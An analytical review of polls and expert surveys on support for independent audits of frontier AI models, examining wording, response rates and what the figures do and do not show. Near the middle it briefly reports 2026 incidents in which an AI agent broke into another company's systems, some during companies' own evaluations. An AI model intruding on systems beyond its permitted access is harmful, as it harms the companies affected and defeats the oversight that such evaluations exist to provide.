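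A researcher could easily estimate how a release delay affects support for audits. A randomly chosen half of the respondents would see the original audit statement, and the other half would see the same statement with "even if this delays the release by three months" added. The difference in agreement between the two groups would be the estimate.

Finding enough people is harder. If the delay cuts agreement from 98% to 80%, the researcher needs about 50 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. That is roughly twice as many people in total as answered in 2023. Detecting a fall from 98% to 90% would take about 140 per version. Asking everyone for the longest delay they would accept would make better use of a small sample. The answers would also be more useful to anyone designing an audit, because a six-month delay is a much greater burden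 than a two-week one.

### Polls of the American public

Pollsters have asked the general public about checks on AI models, and some of their questions mention a cost. The closest match to the 2023 audit statement comes from the polling company Verasight, whose *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June about several possible regulations. One would require AI companies to get "their most powerful AI systems reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and 89% supported it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) breaks this down into 53% who strongly supported the rule and 36% who simply supported it. Support was similar in both parties, at 91% among Democrats and 87% among Republicans, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

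This question mentioned no cost and offered no "not sure" option, which probably raised the figure. In another question, Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or the AI company Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, and 56% chose the option saying they weren't familiar enough with the situation. That question was about a particular dispute, so people had more reason to say they didn't know enough, but some of the 89% surely had no settled view of third-party evaluators either.

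Support was a little lower for a measure with consequences for companies. Verasight found that 81% would give the federal government the power to stop a company from releasing a system that turned out to be risky, eight points fewer than would require an independent review. The difference may be partly due to the change from independent evaluators to the government.

A week earlier, a research and polling organisation had surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the findings, and AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) lists the full questions. Many of the questions included arguments on both sides. On formal safety review before release, for example, voters read supporters' argument that powerful AI needs checks like other products that could affect public safety, and opponents' argument that a review could "create red tape,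 slow innovation, and give government officials too much control". They then answered the question "Do you support or oppose formal safety review for advanced AI models?" 65% supported it, 19% opposed it and 15% were not sure.

None of these questions mentioned an independent third party. In most, the government would do the checking, and in one, the companies would test their own models.

Quinnipiac University released the third poll on 30 September. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults would make AI developers "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) gives a sample of 1,202 adults and a margin of error of 3.5 points. Meeting a standard differs from being audited, since a company could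 claim to meet an independent standard without letting anyone check.

| Poll | Proposal | Drawbacks mentioned | Support | Oppose, or prefer the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Independent third-party review | None | 89% | 11% | Not offered |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards | Slower development | 86% | 9% | 5% gave neither answer |
| AIPI | Safety tests by companies, required by law | Slower innovation, government control | 71% | 13% | 16% |
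| AIPI | Formal review, as for new drugs, instead of light-touch oversight | Red tape, slower innovation | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| AIPI | Formal safety review | Red tape, slower innovation, government control | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| AIPI | Required instead of voluntary government review | None | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| AIPI | Testing by government experts | Slower development, government influence | 59% | 23% | 18% |

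About half of the 24-point gap between Verasight's 89% and the 65% support for formal review disappears when people who were not sure are left out. Among voters who took a side, support for formal review was 65 ÷ (65 + 19), or 77%. The other 12 points could come from mentioning drawbacks, the change of reviewer, or differences between the samples, so the full gap does not measure the effect of mentioning drawbacks.

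AIPI's own results don't suggest that drawbacks explain most of the differences in support. Required government review got 65% with no drawback mentioned, the same as formal review with three. Safety testing by companies got more support than either, despite warnings about slower innovation and government control. AIPI concluded that support for oversight persists across framings, which is fair in that oversight won every time. But AIPI didn't publish any proposal both with and without the drawbacks, so its poll can't show how much they reduced support.

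Quinnipiac's 86% may not show that support holds up when scrutiny has a drawback, because most of its respondents probably didn't see slower development as one. Asked what US AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. To those people, "even if it slows down AI development" may have sounded like a benefit. An earlier Gallup poll has the same weakness. In that poll, 80% would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% put speed first. People might be less willing to accept falling behind China. Claims Journal notes that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents agreed that staying ahead of China is important, and that it's unclear how they would rank this against safety.

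Some polls are even less directly about audits. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reported in July that three-quarters of Massachusetts voters favoured regulations that would create a commission on AI. The commission would consider the hiring of third-party auditors, among other things, so a voter could support the plan without having an opinion on auditors.

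People who agree with a statement that mentions no downside therefore probably like the idea, but their agreement is poor evidence of what they would sacrifice for it. Within a four-month period, Americans' support for some kind of safety check or standard ranged from 59% to 89%, depending on the proposal and the wording. The experts' 98% agreement has the same limitation, because someone who would accept a six-month delay and someone who would withdraw their support after a week could both have ticked "strongly agree".

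The public's answers can't stand in for the missing answers from researchers, because an audit would affect the two groups differently. If an audit delays a model by three months, most voters wait a little longer for a product they may not want, since 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. An engineer at the lab might lose a lead over a rival and some of the value of their shares. Voters may also want outside review for a reason that staff don't share, since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

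Staff also know more than voters about the testing, which could make them more or less willing to accept a delay. Those who have seen how rushed the company's own safety tests are might accept a longer delay than voters would, while those who think outside testers only repeat the company's work might object to even a week's delay.

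## Experts' ratings of audits as a way to reduce particular risks

Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey thought labs should commission outside audits, but people can support audits as good conduct without expecting them to prevent much harm. The following year, Uuk and colleagues asked a broader group of experts how well 27 measures, including audits, would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors such as digital infrastructure; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; and harmful bias and discrimination. They invited 303 people, and 76 (25%) gave ratings.

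The risk categories come from the European Union's AI Act, which passed in 2024 and called for codes of practice for general-purpose models by May 2025. The authors wanted to inform those codes, so they asked only about the largest models, those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. At the time that probably meant models like GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Another, Noemi Dreksler, had also worked on the 2023 survey.

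### What the respondents rated

The authors collected measures from research papers, company policies and government documents, looking for ones that could plausibly reduce risk and ones that experts had recommended before. Fifteen people then rated an early list of 37 measures ahead of a workshop in June 2024, and the authors used their ratings to refine the list. A measure that looked hopeless would probably not have reached the 76 respondents, so it isn't surprising that most measures received fairly high ratings.

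Respondents rated third-party audits in which an auditor from government or an independent body could fine-tune the model or use other suitable technical means.

Respondents rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would "effectively reduce" each of four risks, which made 108 ratings per person. They used a five-step scale like the one used in 2023, and could also answer "I don't know" or "Not feasible". They then chose the ten measures they thought would reduce risk most in combination, and could explain their answers in writing.

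All 76 experts rated all four risks, whatever their specialism. Only 12 specialised in CBRN risks and AI, so most ratings of audits as a protection against biological weapons came from people who work on other topics.

### How audits compared with other measures

Between 62% and 87% of respondents agreed that audits would reduce risk, depending on the area. The table compares audits with three related measures. Incident reporting means telling the relevant people about accidents, near misses and security threats. A pre-deployment risk assessment, which a company can do internally, looks for dangerous capabilities and possible misuse. In an external assessment of testing, outsiders check how a company tests for dangerous capabilities. The figures in brackets are the shares who strongly agreed.

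| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias and discrimination | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | 79% (34%) | 62% (29%) | 87% (43%) | 79% (46%) | 64% |
| Incident reporting | 91% (58%) | 72% (36%) | 91% (58%) | 70% (33%) | 55% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 82% (36%) | 70% (29%) | 86% (47%) | 78% (43%) | 53% |
| External assessment of testing | 79% (36%) | 63% (25%) | 83% (41%) | 74% (33%) | 45% |

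Each respondent accounts for 1.3 percentage points, so many of the gaps are tiny. On CBRN risks, 66 people agreed that audits would help and 65 agreed that risk assessments would. The gap between incident reporting and audits is larger for critical sectors, where nine more people agreed that incident reporting would help and 18 more strongly agreed.

Experts rated audits lowest for democratic processes, where 11 somewhat disagreed that audits would help, 8 were neutral and 6 didn't know. This makes sense if an audit is mainly a test of what a model can do. An auditor can check before release whether a model gives useful advice on culturing a pathogen, but the model's effect on an election depends on who uses it, for what, and how many voters see the results, and most of that happens after the audit.

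79% of respondents agreed that audits would help reduce bias. Only giving approved outside researchers advanced access to the model scored higher, at 80%. The high rating for audits is perhaps surprising, since bias can also depend on how people use a model, but respondents may have been thinking of biases that show up directly in a model's answers. A tester can measure these by changing the name or gender in a question and comparing the replies.

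Strong agreement was also less common than in 2023, when 84% strongly agreed that labs should commission audits. For every risk in the 2024 survey, fewer than half strongly agreed that audits would reduce it. The two samples differ, so the change in question may not fully explain the gap. Still, such a gap would be expected if many experts think labs should obviously commission audits but are only fairly confident that audits work.

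The phrase "effectively reduce" doesn't specify the size of the reduction. Respondents could agree whether they expected audits to prevent one in ten serious incidents or nine in ten. The 87% for CBRN risks is the share of respondents who agreed, not an estimate of how much audits would reduce those risks.

### The 98% who thought audits feasible

Uuk and colleagues report that 98% of experts thought audits technically feasible. Respondents could choose "Not feasible" if they thought the science or technology was too immature to implement a measure robustly, and 2.3% of answers about audits were "Not feasible". The 98% counts all other answers, including those from people who answered "I don't know" and people who thought audits would achieve nothing.

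The 2.3% can't be a share of 76 people, since one person would be 1.3% and two would be 2.6%. It looks like an average across the four risks, which would mean respondents chose "Not feasible" in only 7 of 304 ratings. But respondents who thought audits were technically possible had no reason to choose it, even if they also thought audits were politically hopeless or too expensive.

No measure scored poorly on feasibility. Experts rated customer identity checks the least feasible, but answered "Not feasible" only 9% of the time.

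### Choosing ten measures

The top-ten question is more informative than the ratings because respondents had to choose only ten of the 27 measures. If they had chosen at random, each measure would have appeared on about 37% of lists. Audits appeared on 64% (49 people), more than any other measure, followed by incident reporting (42 people), whistleblower protections (41) and pre-deployment risk assessments (40).

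Respondents also rated other kinds of outside scrutiny separately from audits. Advanced access for outside researchers had ratings close to those of audits, with between 66% and 82% agreeing that it would reduce each risk. Yet only 30 people put it in their top ten, barely more than would be expected by chance, and 34 chose external assessment of testing. Respondents may have thought that a proper audit would make the other two less necessary, since an auditor who can test the model directly has less need to inspect the company's own tests.

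Uuk and colleagues note that the survey was complicated and that differences between the ratings and the top tens may reflect inconsistent answers rather than real preferences. Some respondents were probably tired after giving 108 ratings.

AI safety experts were the most likely to put audits in their top ten, with 22 of the 29 (76%) doing so. Among specialists in the other four fields, 27 of 47 (57%) did. That is still well above chance, and it is some of the best evidence that support for audits extends beyond the AI safety community. People who study elections or discrimination have less reason to share that community's assumptions, although the authors chose them for their work on AI.

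An important limit of the top-ten question was that respondents didn't have to consider cost when choosing between, for example, an expensive audit and a cheap reporting form.

### Doubts in the written answers

Respondents wrote about 120 pages of comments, which the researchers read. They used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to help find patterns and shorten summaries, and people then checked the results. The paper mostly reports what "some" or "many" experts wrote, so it is hard to tell how common each view was.

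Supporters valued an unbiased view from outside and thought that auditors might notice risks that a company would overlook. Many wanted audits to include red teaming. But respondents also had several doubts:

- There were no standard methods for evaluating a model, so two auditors could test the same model differently and reach different verdicts.
- Auditors might lack the necessary expertise, or be too close to the company they were auditing.
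- Tests before release could miss effects that only appear in the real world, particularly biases and harms that build up slowly.
- Audits could delay releases.

Methods were still a concern in April 2026, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) described "little consensus" on how outsiders should evaluate models, what they should cover, or how companies should disclose the results and act on them. Researchers do seem to think the problem is worth working on. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, asked experts to rate research areas for importance and tractability. It multiplied the two scores to measure how promising each area was, and six of the top ten were ways to improve evaluations of dangerous capabilities. This result concerns the quality of the tests, however, and doesn't show whether experts would prefer third parties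 or the companies themselves to run them.

Several respondents to the 2024 survey suggested ways to make auditors more independent of the labs. One suggestion was a tax on technology companies to pay for outside safety work, so that labs would no longer choose and pay their own examiners. Others wanted incentives for independent assessors to enter the field, or "white-box" access for government evaluators, which would let them study a model's inner workings as well as its answers. None of these proposals was among the 27 measures that respondents rated.

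Respondents who commented on risk assessments similarly thought that much depended on who carried them out, and some feared that a company would assess itself too leniently because it wanted to release the model. Respondents still rated risk assessments about as highly as audits, possibly because of the instructions they were given.

### The assumption of good auditors

Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to rate each measure under ideal conditions, with legal backing, proper implementation by the company and a capable regulator. This was reasonable, because low ratings for audits could otherwise have reflected doubts about Congress or the European Commission rather than audits themselves.

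But the instruction can make a large difference to what a rating means. Suppose an expert believes that a good audit would prevent 40% of the serious harm a model would otherwise cause. The same expert sees a 50% chance that the law will require audits, a 50% chance that a required audit will be done well, and a 60% chance that a regulator will act on a well-done audit that finds a problem. If an audit is useless unless all three conditions hold, the expected reduction is:

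0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 6%

Experts who followed the instruction would base their ratings of audits on the 40% figure, although the 6% would matter more to a government deciding whether to fund audits.

The instruction could also change how the measures compare. Internal assessments are criticized mainly because a company has a motive to find its own model safe. Someone who assumes that the assessment is "well executed" largely assumes away that problem, and with it the main reason to bring in an outsider. Auditors can also be incompetent or captured, but independence is supposed to be their advantage. The survey may therefore have understated how much better experts think audits are than internal assessments in practice.

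Some respondents evidently found the instruction hard to follow, because they wrote about weak auditors and missing standards anyway. If those doubts lowered their ratings, the results describe some mixture of ideal and realistic audits. It is also unclear what "well executed" means for an audit when there is no agreed way to do one.

The instruction may also help explain why mandatory audits did so much worse in the Delphi study by Romanosky and colleagues, which covered feasibility as well as desirability. The two groups were different and the Delphi group was tiny, so the comparison proves little. But the results are compatible if experts think audits would work under a competent regulator and doubt the United States will have one.

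The paper's conclusion that regulators should mandate independent audits goes further than its evidence. Respondents said audits would help *if* the law required them and everyone did their job. Whether the law should require them also depends on what they cost, what else the money could buy, and how likely the assumptions are to hold. One of the assumptions has since become more realistic, because the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires independent external assessors under certain conditions, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

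### Six people from industry

Six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues had targeted about 52 industry experts, so roughly 12% of them answered, compared with 27% of the academics and 29% of the experts at nonprofits.

The six industry respondents are too few to represent AI companies, and some of them may not have worked at an AI lab. The paper breaks down the top-ten choices by area of expertise but not by employer. Ten respondents did not agree that audits would help with CBRN risks, the area where audits got their highest ratings, and those ten could include anywhere from none to all six of the industry respondents.

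The authors acknowledge that academics and nonprofit staff may be more worried about AI than people in industry, and that the survey may have missed practical knowledge about whether the measures are feasible. The second problem seems more serious for audits. Unlike most experts on election law, people who have prepared a model for release know how long it takes to give outsiders secure access and which tests a company would have to repeat after a late change to the model.

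Three-quarters of the 303 people invited to the 2024 survey didn't answer, so the share of all 303 who agreed that audits would reduce CBRN risks could be anywhere from 22%, if all the nonrespondents disagreed, to 97%, if they all agreed. Too few people answered to establish majority support among those invited for any measure. In the 2023 survey, audits had majority support among the people invited even if everyone who didn't answer is counted as opposed.

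### Expert surveys published in 2025 and 2026

The most relevant later survey, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), is about limits set in advance that trigger extra precautions when an AI system exceeds them. A threshold might concern the computing power used in training, what a model can do, or the estimated risk of harm. The survey reports the views of 166 of the 379 experts invited (44%). Most of those invited belonged to a network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, and the rest were AI researchers from outside the network. The respondents answered in September and October 2024, at about the same time as those in the survey by Uuk and colleagues.

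Respondents generally agreed that thresholds should be "verifiable by external actors" and that governments should be able to enforce them. They also thought conflicts of interest could lead companies to underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. About 115 people answered a question about who should verify whether a system has exceeded a threshold. The options included accredited third parties, state actors and AI companies. The order of the options in the paper's chart suggests that accredited third parties had the most support and that a version also allowing unaccredited auditors had the least.

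This is closer to a workable audit than the statement in the 2023 survey, because the auditor has a specific question to answer. It also suggests that experts care about the auditor's credentials, which neither of the earlier surveys tested. However, respondents to the thresholds survey were never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have implied they were. Respondents could support outside verification of any thresholds that exist without wanting every powerful model audited before release. They also saw limitations in current model evaluations, which accredited auditors would have to use too.

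Other recent expert surveys are sometimes cited in debates about AI oversight but provide no evidence about audits. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, has no questions about outside testing of models. The closest question asked respondents to forecast how likely it was that a binding treaty with a means of verification or enforcement would be in force by 2035. Someone who strongly supports such a treaty could still answer "very unlikely".

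Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security*, with support from the Future of Life Institute. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government. The report's foreword describes agreement that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of the results, quotes one respondent's complaint that policymakers depend on industry voices and have "no independent capacity for evaluation".

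That complaint is about what the government can do for itself, so a government could solve the problem by hiring its own testers, without labs commissioning anyone. The summary also reports that 93% of the 42 people who completed the cybersecurity questions favoured mandatory regulation to reduce cybersecurity risks from AI, but such regulation could take many forms besides audits. The survey is stronger evidence that security officials distrust what companies tell them than that they want a particular kind of outside check.

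The survey's timing also matters. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the lead author's warning that the survey closed just before an AI agent broke into another company's systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several such incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, including some that happened while companies were evaluating their own models. Experts who heard about these incidents might have become more supportive of outside auditors, or they might have concluded that testing a powerful model is itself dangerous and that fewer people should do it.

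## What large surveys of machine-learning researchers asked

The expert surveys reached a few hundred people at most, nearly all of whom already worked on AI, policy or security. Labs recruit from a much larger group, the people who publish machine-learning research. Since 2016, three research teams have collected more than 8,000 responses from this group, on subjects from human extinction to copyright. None of the published results includes a question about third-party model audits like the one in the 2023 expert survey, so at best they offer indirect evidence from questions about related subjects.

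### Reviewing research before publication

The question most closely related to outside scrutiny comes from a survey in autumn 2019. A group of political scientists and AI governance specialists, two of whom later worked on the 2023 expert survey, wrote to researchers who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They received 524 replies, a 17% response rate, and published the results in 2021.

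A majority of respondents thought that machine-learning institutions should review research before publication to assess its potential harms. The subject was topical when the survey took place because OpenAI, fearing misuse, was still withholding the full version of GPT-2, a language model it had announced in February 2019.

Pre-publication review resembles a pre-deployment audit because someone checks finished work for dangers before its release and may delay it. In one respect, the answers about review are better evidence of commitment than the 98% agreement on audits in 2023. An academic can say OpenAI should commission audits without giving anything up, but machine-learning researchers who supported review were accepting a check on their own work in a field where careers depend on publishing quickly.

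But reviewing papers and auditing models differ in more important ways. An institution can review its own papers without involving outsiders. Reviewers read a description of a method and consider what others might do with it, while auditors test a working system. A company can also release a powerful model without publishing a paper, which leaves nothing to review. Schuett and colleagues treated the two as separate practices in 2023, and 50 of their 51 respondents agreed with each. In a less enthusiastic group, support for one could easily be much higher than for the other.

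The 2019 survey also asked researchers how much they trusted various bodies to shape AI in the public interest. Trust was high for international and scientific organisations, moderate for most Western technology companies, and low for national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. This is some reason to expect researchers to welcome outside checks, particularly by a scientific body. However, someone could trust a scientific society to set research norms and still doubt that it could test a commercial product. The answers are also old, given before Anthropic existed and three years before the release of ChatGPT.

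Experts' trust in companies seems to depend on where they work. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts at universities are much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence in companies to use AI responsibly. A mostly academic sample could therefore overstate how much lab employees distrust their employers' own checks.

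### What the 70% in the AI Impacts survey measures

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has published surveys of conference authors from 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 70% of the 1,329 people who answered the question wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority (34% said "much more" and 36% "more"). Another 22% said "about the same", 6% "less" and 2% "much less".

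The share of researchers who wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. A separate 2019 survey found 68%, so most of the rise seems to have happened before 2020. The figure barely changed after ChatGPT's release and the public debate that followed.

The questionnaire defined safety research as AI-related research that is "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" instead of improving what the systems can do. The examples were:

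- making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret;
- studying long-term existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future;
- formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification;
- policy research on how to maximise AI's benefits to the public.

Half of the versions added a fifth example, on methods to identify, measure and reduce bias. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the answers with and without this example (p = 0.564), so they combined the answers.

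Every example is a kind of research. A lab could double its spending on all of them without giving outsiders access to its models, and a government could fund them at universities without requiring anything of labs. Some of this research would help auditors, who lack agreed methods, but a respondent could want better methods and still prefer that companies apply them privately.

The other published questions cover when AI will outperform humans, how fast technology would advance afterwards, whether users will understand AI decisions, how worrying eleven scenarios are, and how likely AI is to cause human extinction. None is about audits, regulation or any other obligation on companies, so advocates can't cite the 70% as support for third-party audits or for regulation.

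Several answers show concerns that might lead a researcher to want audits. For instance, 73% of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. An auditor can test a model for that kind of help, but someone with this worry might prefer to limit who can use the model, or to regulate the laboratories that sell DNA.

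The answers about understanding AI are even harder to interpret as views on audits. Only 20% of the 912 respondents thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Someone who doubts this might want more outside testing because nobody can trust the system's own explanations, or might conclude that auditors won't understand the system any better than anyone else.

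The safety research question also didn't mention a trade-off. AI Impacts came closer to doing so when it asked about the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an advanced AI system pursue what people want. After reading a summary of the problem, 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important in the field. Only 31% said working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 30% said it was less valuable. Alignment is narrower than safety research, so the results of the two questions aren't directly comparable. Still, support for prioritizing something can fall a lot when people have to weigh it against alternatives.

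In a group of 671 respondents, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher with that view could favour more safety research by specialists but see mandatory audits as a concession to public alarm.

### Who answered, and whether it matters

Nearly all the uncertainty about the 70% figure comes from people who didn't reply to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which had a response rate of 15%. If the 70% holds for all respondents, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 10.5% to 95.5%, depending on how the others would have answered. The random selection of 1,329 people from among the respondents adds only about 2.5 percentage points of uncertainty either way.

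A more useful calculation is how different those people would have to be to overturn the result. If *x* is the share of nonrespondents who want more safety research, the share among everyone invited is:

0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × *x*

This falls below 50% only if *x* is below about 46%, which would require nonrespondents to be 24 points less favourable than respondents. That is possible, but it would be a large gap for a survey whose invitation didn't mention safety.

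AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, argues that a gap of that size is unlikely. Its first point is that a 15% response rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26% and predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This shows that AI Impacts recruited respondents competently, but a normal response rate can still produce a skewed sample.

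The evidence on dropouts is stronger. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so researchers who thought the questions alarmist didn't quit partway in large numbers. Some may have left before starting, since around 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none. Before answering, they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third.

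AI Impacts also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Some groups were clearly less likely to take part:

| Group | Likelihood of responding, relative to the average |
|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% |
| Women | 66% |
| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% |
| People in Asia | 84% |

The first row matters most for anyone interested in labs, because the people who could put pressure on an employer were the least likely to answer. Their lower response rate probably has little effect on the 70% figure, however. Suppose a quarter of the people invited worked in industry, and only 50% of them wanted more safety research. Industry would then make up about 15% of respondents, and 73.6% of the other respondents would have to be in favour for the overall figure to reach 70%. Weighting industry at a quarter instead would lower that figure to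 about 68%.

The third row partly supports Margaret Mitchell's worry that the survey attracted junior people. But seniority made little difference to one of the survey's most contentious results. An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was given at least a 5% chance by 57.8% of all respondents and 59.0% of those with at least 1,000 citations.

People worried about AI may still have been more willing to take part for reasons that don't show up in their job or citation count. AI Impacts concedes that safety researchers probably were, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject little or very little still gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence against the idea that the most worried respondents produced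 the extinction figure. AI Impacts doesn't present the same check for the safety research question, though it would be just as easy to do.

The organisation ran a fourth survey in 2024. Its *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025 and still did in June 2026. The 2023 answers therefore appear to be the latest published in the series.

### Faster or slower progress

AI Impacts asked another group which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the 675 who answered, 34.7% chose a slower rate, 26.9% the current rate and 38.4% a faster one. In a sample this size, the 3.7-point lead for "faster" could easily be due to chance. Few chose the extremes, with 15.6% choosing "much faster" and 4.8% "much slower".

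The first group would not necessarily support audits, nor the last oppose them, even though audits can delay releases. Respondents had to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally", but an audit could delay one lab by three months while its rivals carried on. That assumption excludes the fear of falling behind, which is one of the main reasons a lab might refuse an audit.

People can also want both fast progress and outside checks, just as airline passengers benefit from rapid improvements in aircraft and still expect independent certification. A researcher might think that audits speed up progress over five years by preventing an accident that would turn the public against AI. Conversely, someone who wants much slower progress might distrust audits because a company can use a favourable report to justify continuing.

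The team at University College London (UCL) asked about speed differently in 2024. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. This result looks less favourable to speed than the AI Impacts result, but the two are compatible because people who want somewhat faster progress, or are content with the current rate, could still reject "as quickly as possible" as too extreme. Neither result covers who should test a model.

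### The University College London survey

The UCL team came nearer to questions of oversight than AI Impacts did. O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024. They borrowed some questions from polls of the British public, so that they could compare the two groups. The items that come closest to outside scrutiny all leave out the central feature of an audit:

| Subject of the question | Answer | What it leaves out |
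|---|---|---|
| Whether it is important that regulators consider AI's impact on different groups | Almost all agreed | Whether a regulator, or anyone else, may inspect a model |
| Whether the creators of AI systems should have to answer for the effects those systems have | Two-thirds agreed | Any check before harm occurs |
| Whether the technology industry has too big a role in setting AI research priorities | A majority agreed | Scrutiny of the industry's products |
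| Whether advanced AI models should be open-source | Most agreed | Who, if anyone, should test the models |

The result on responsibility surprised the UCL team, who had expected researchers to blame users. It shows that many researchers want someone on the developers' side to answer for harm. But holding developers responsible after harm occurs can be an alternative to inspecting their models beforehand, and someone might argue that a company facing large damages will test its models properly without supervision. Participants in the 2023 expert workshop even named liability as an obstacle to safety practices.

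Support for open-source models may reflect a wish for scrutiny, since outsiders could examine them without the developer's permission, but it may equally reflect a wish to use the models cheaply or build on them. The UCL team didn't define "open-source". An open release is also a poor substitute for a pre-deployment audit, because by the time outsiders can look for dangers, everyone else has the model too.

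The questionnaire also asked who should be responsible for the safe use of AI. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation lists among its main findings that researchers and the public disagreed on this. A preference for one body would help someone choose an auditor, though a body can be responsible for safe use without testing models itself.

Perhaps the best evidence that researchers would accept limits on companies comes from a question about training data. Only a quarter thought AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images, while more than 65% wanted companies either to get explicit permission from creators or to let them opt out. Either rule would make models harder and more expensive to build. Support for explicit permission, the strictest option, was almost as high in industry (43%) as in academia (47%), so working for a company doesn't necessarily make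 researchers oppose rules that burden companies. However, the industry respondents could work at any firm, and many probably don't train large models.

The sectors did differ on whether the public worries too much about AI's risks. Researchers in firms were more likely to think so, which could make them less receptive to audits whose main purpose is to reassure people.

The survey's most widely reported result, on existential risk, comes from the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common category (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%.

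That figure depends partly on how the team divided the categories. "Alignment and control", which covers whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control, had 4.0%. If no answer fell into both categories, they would together account for 7.4% and rank fourth, just above jobs. Adding the categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment would bring the total to at most 12%. So worry about AI escaping control is more common than the 3% suggests, although it is still a minority's main concern.

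In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the UCL team, answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". The evidence doesn't support such a broad answer, because a question about people's single greatest worry can't show what else worries them. The result is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5%. A researcher who gave that estimate could still name misinformation as their greatest worry because it is already happening.

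Worry about extinction is a poor guide to support for audits. Auditors can test whether a model helps criminals, invents facts or treats groups unequally, and these were among the concerns that UCL's respondents mentioned more often than extinction. Neither the 3% nor the 70% is therefore evidence of whether researchers want audits.

The UCL answers are also weaker evidence of what the field thinks. The analysed responses came from 4.3% of the people invited, so although two-thirds of them agreed on responsibility, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 3% to 99%, depending on how the rest would have answered. Tech Brew also pointed out that the respondents answered before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before replying.

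### The dispute over framing and funding

The two teams disagree about how to survey AI researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote that AI Impacts had framed its survey "in ways that undermine the value of its findings". They mainly object that AI Impacts treated researchers as forecasters with special insight into the future and asked them for probabilities of catastrophe. They think this hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion within the field. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

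Others had made similar criticisms. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part.

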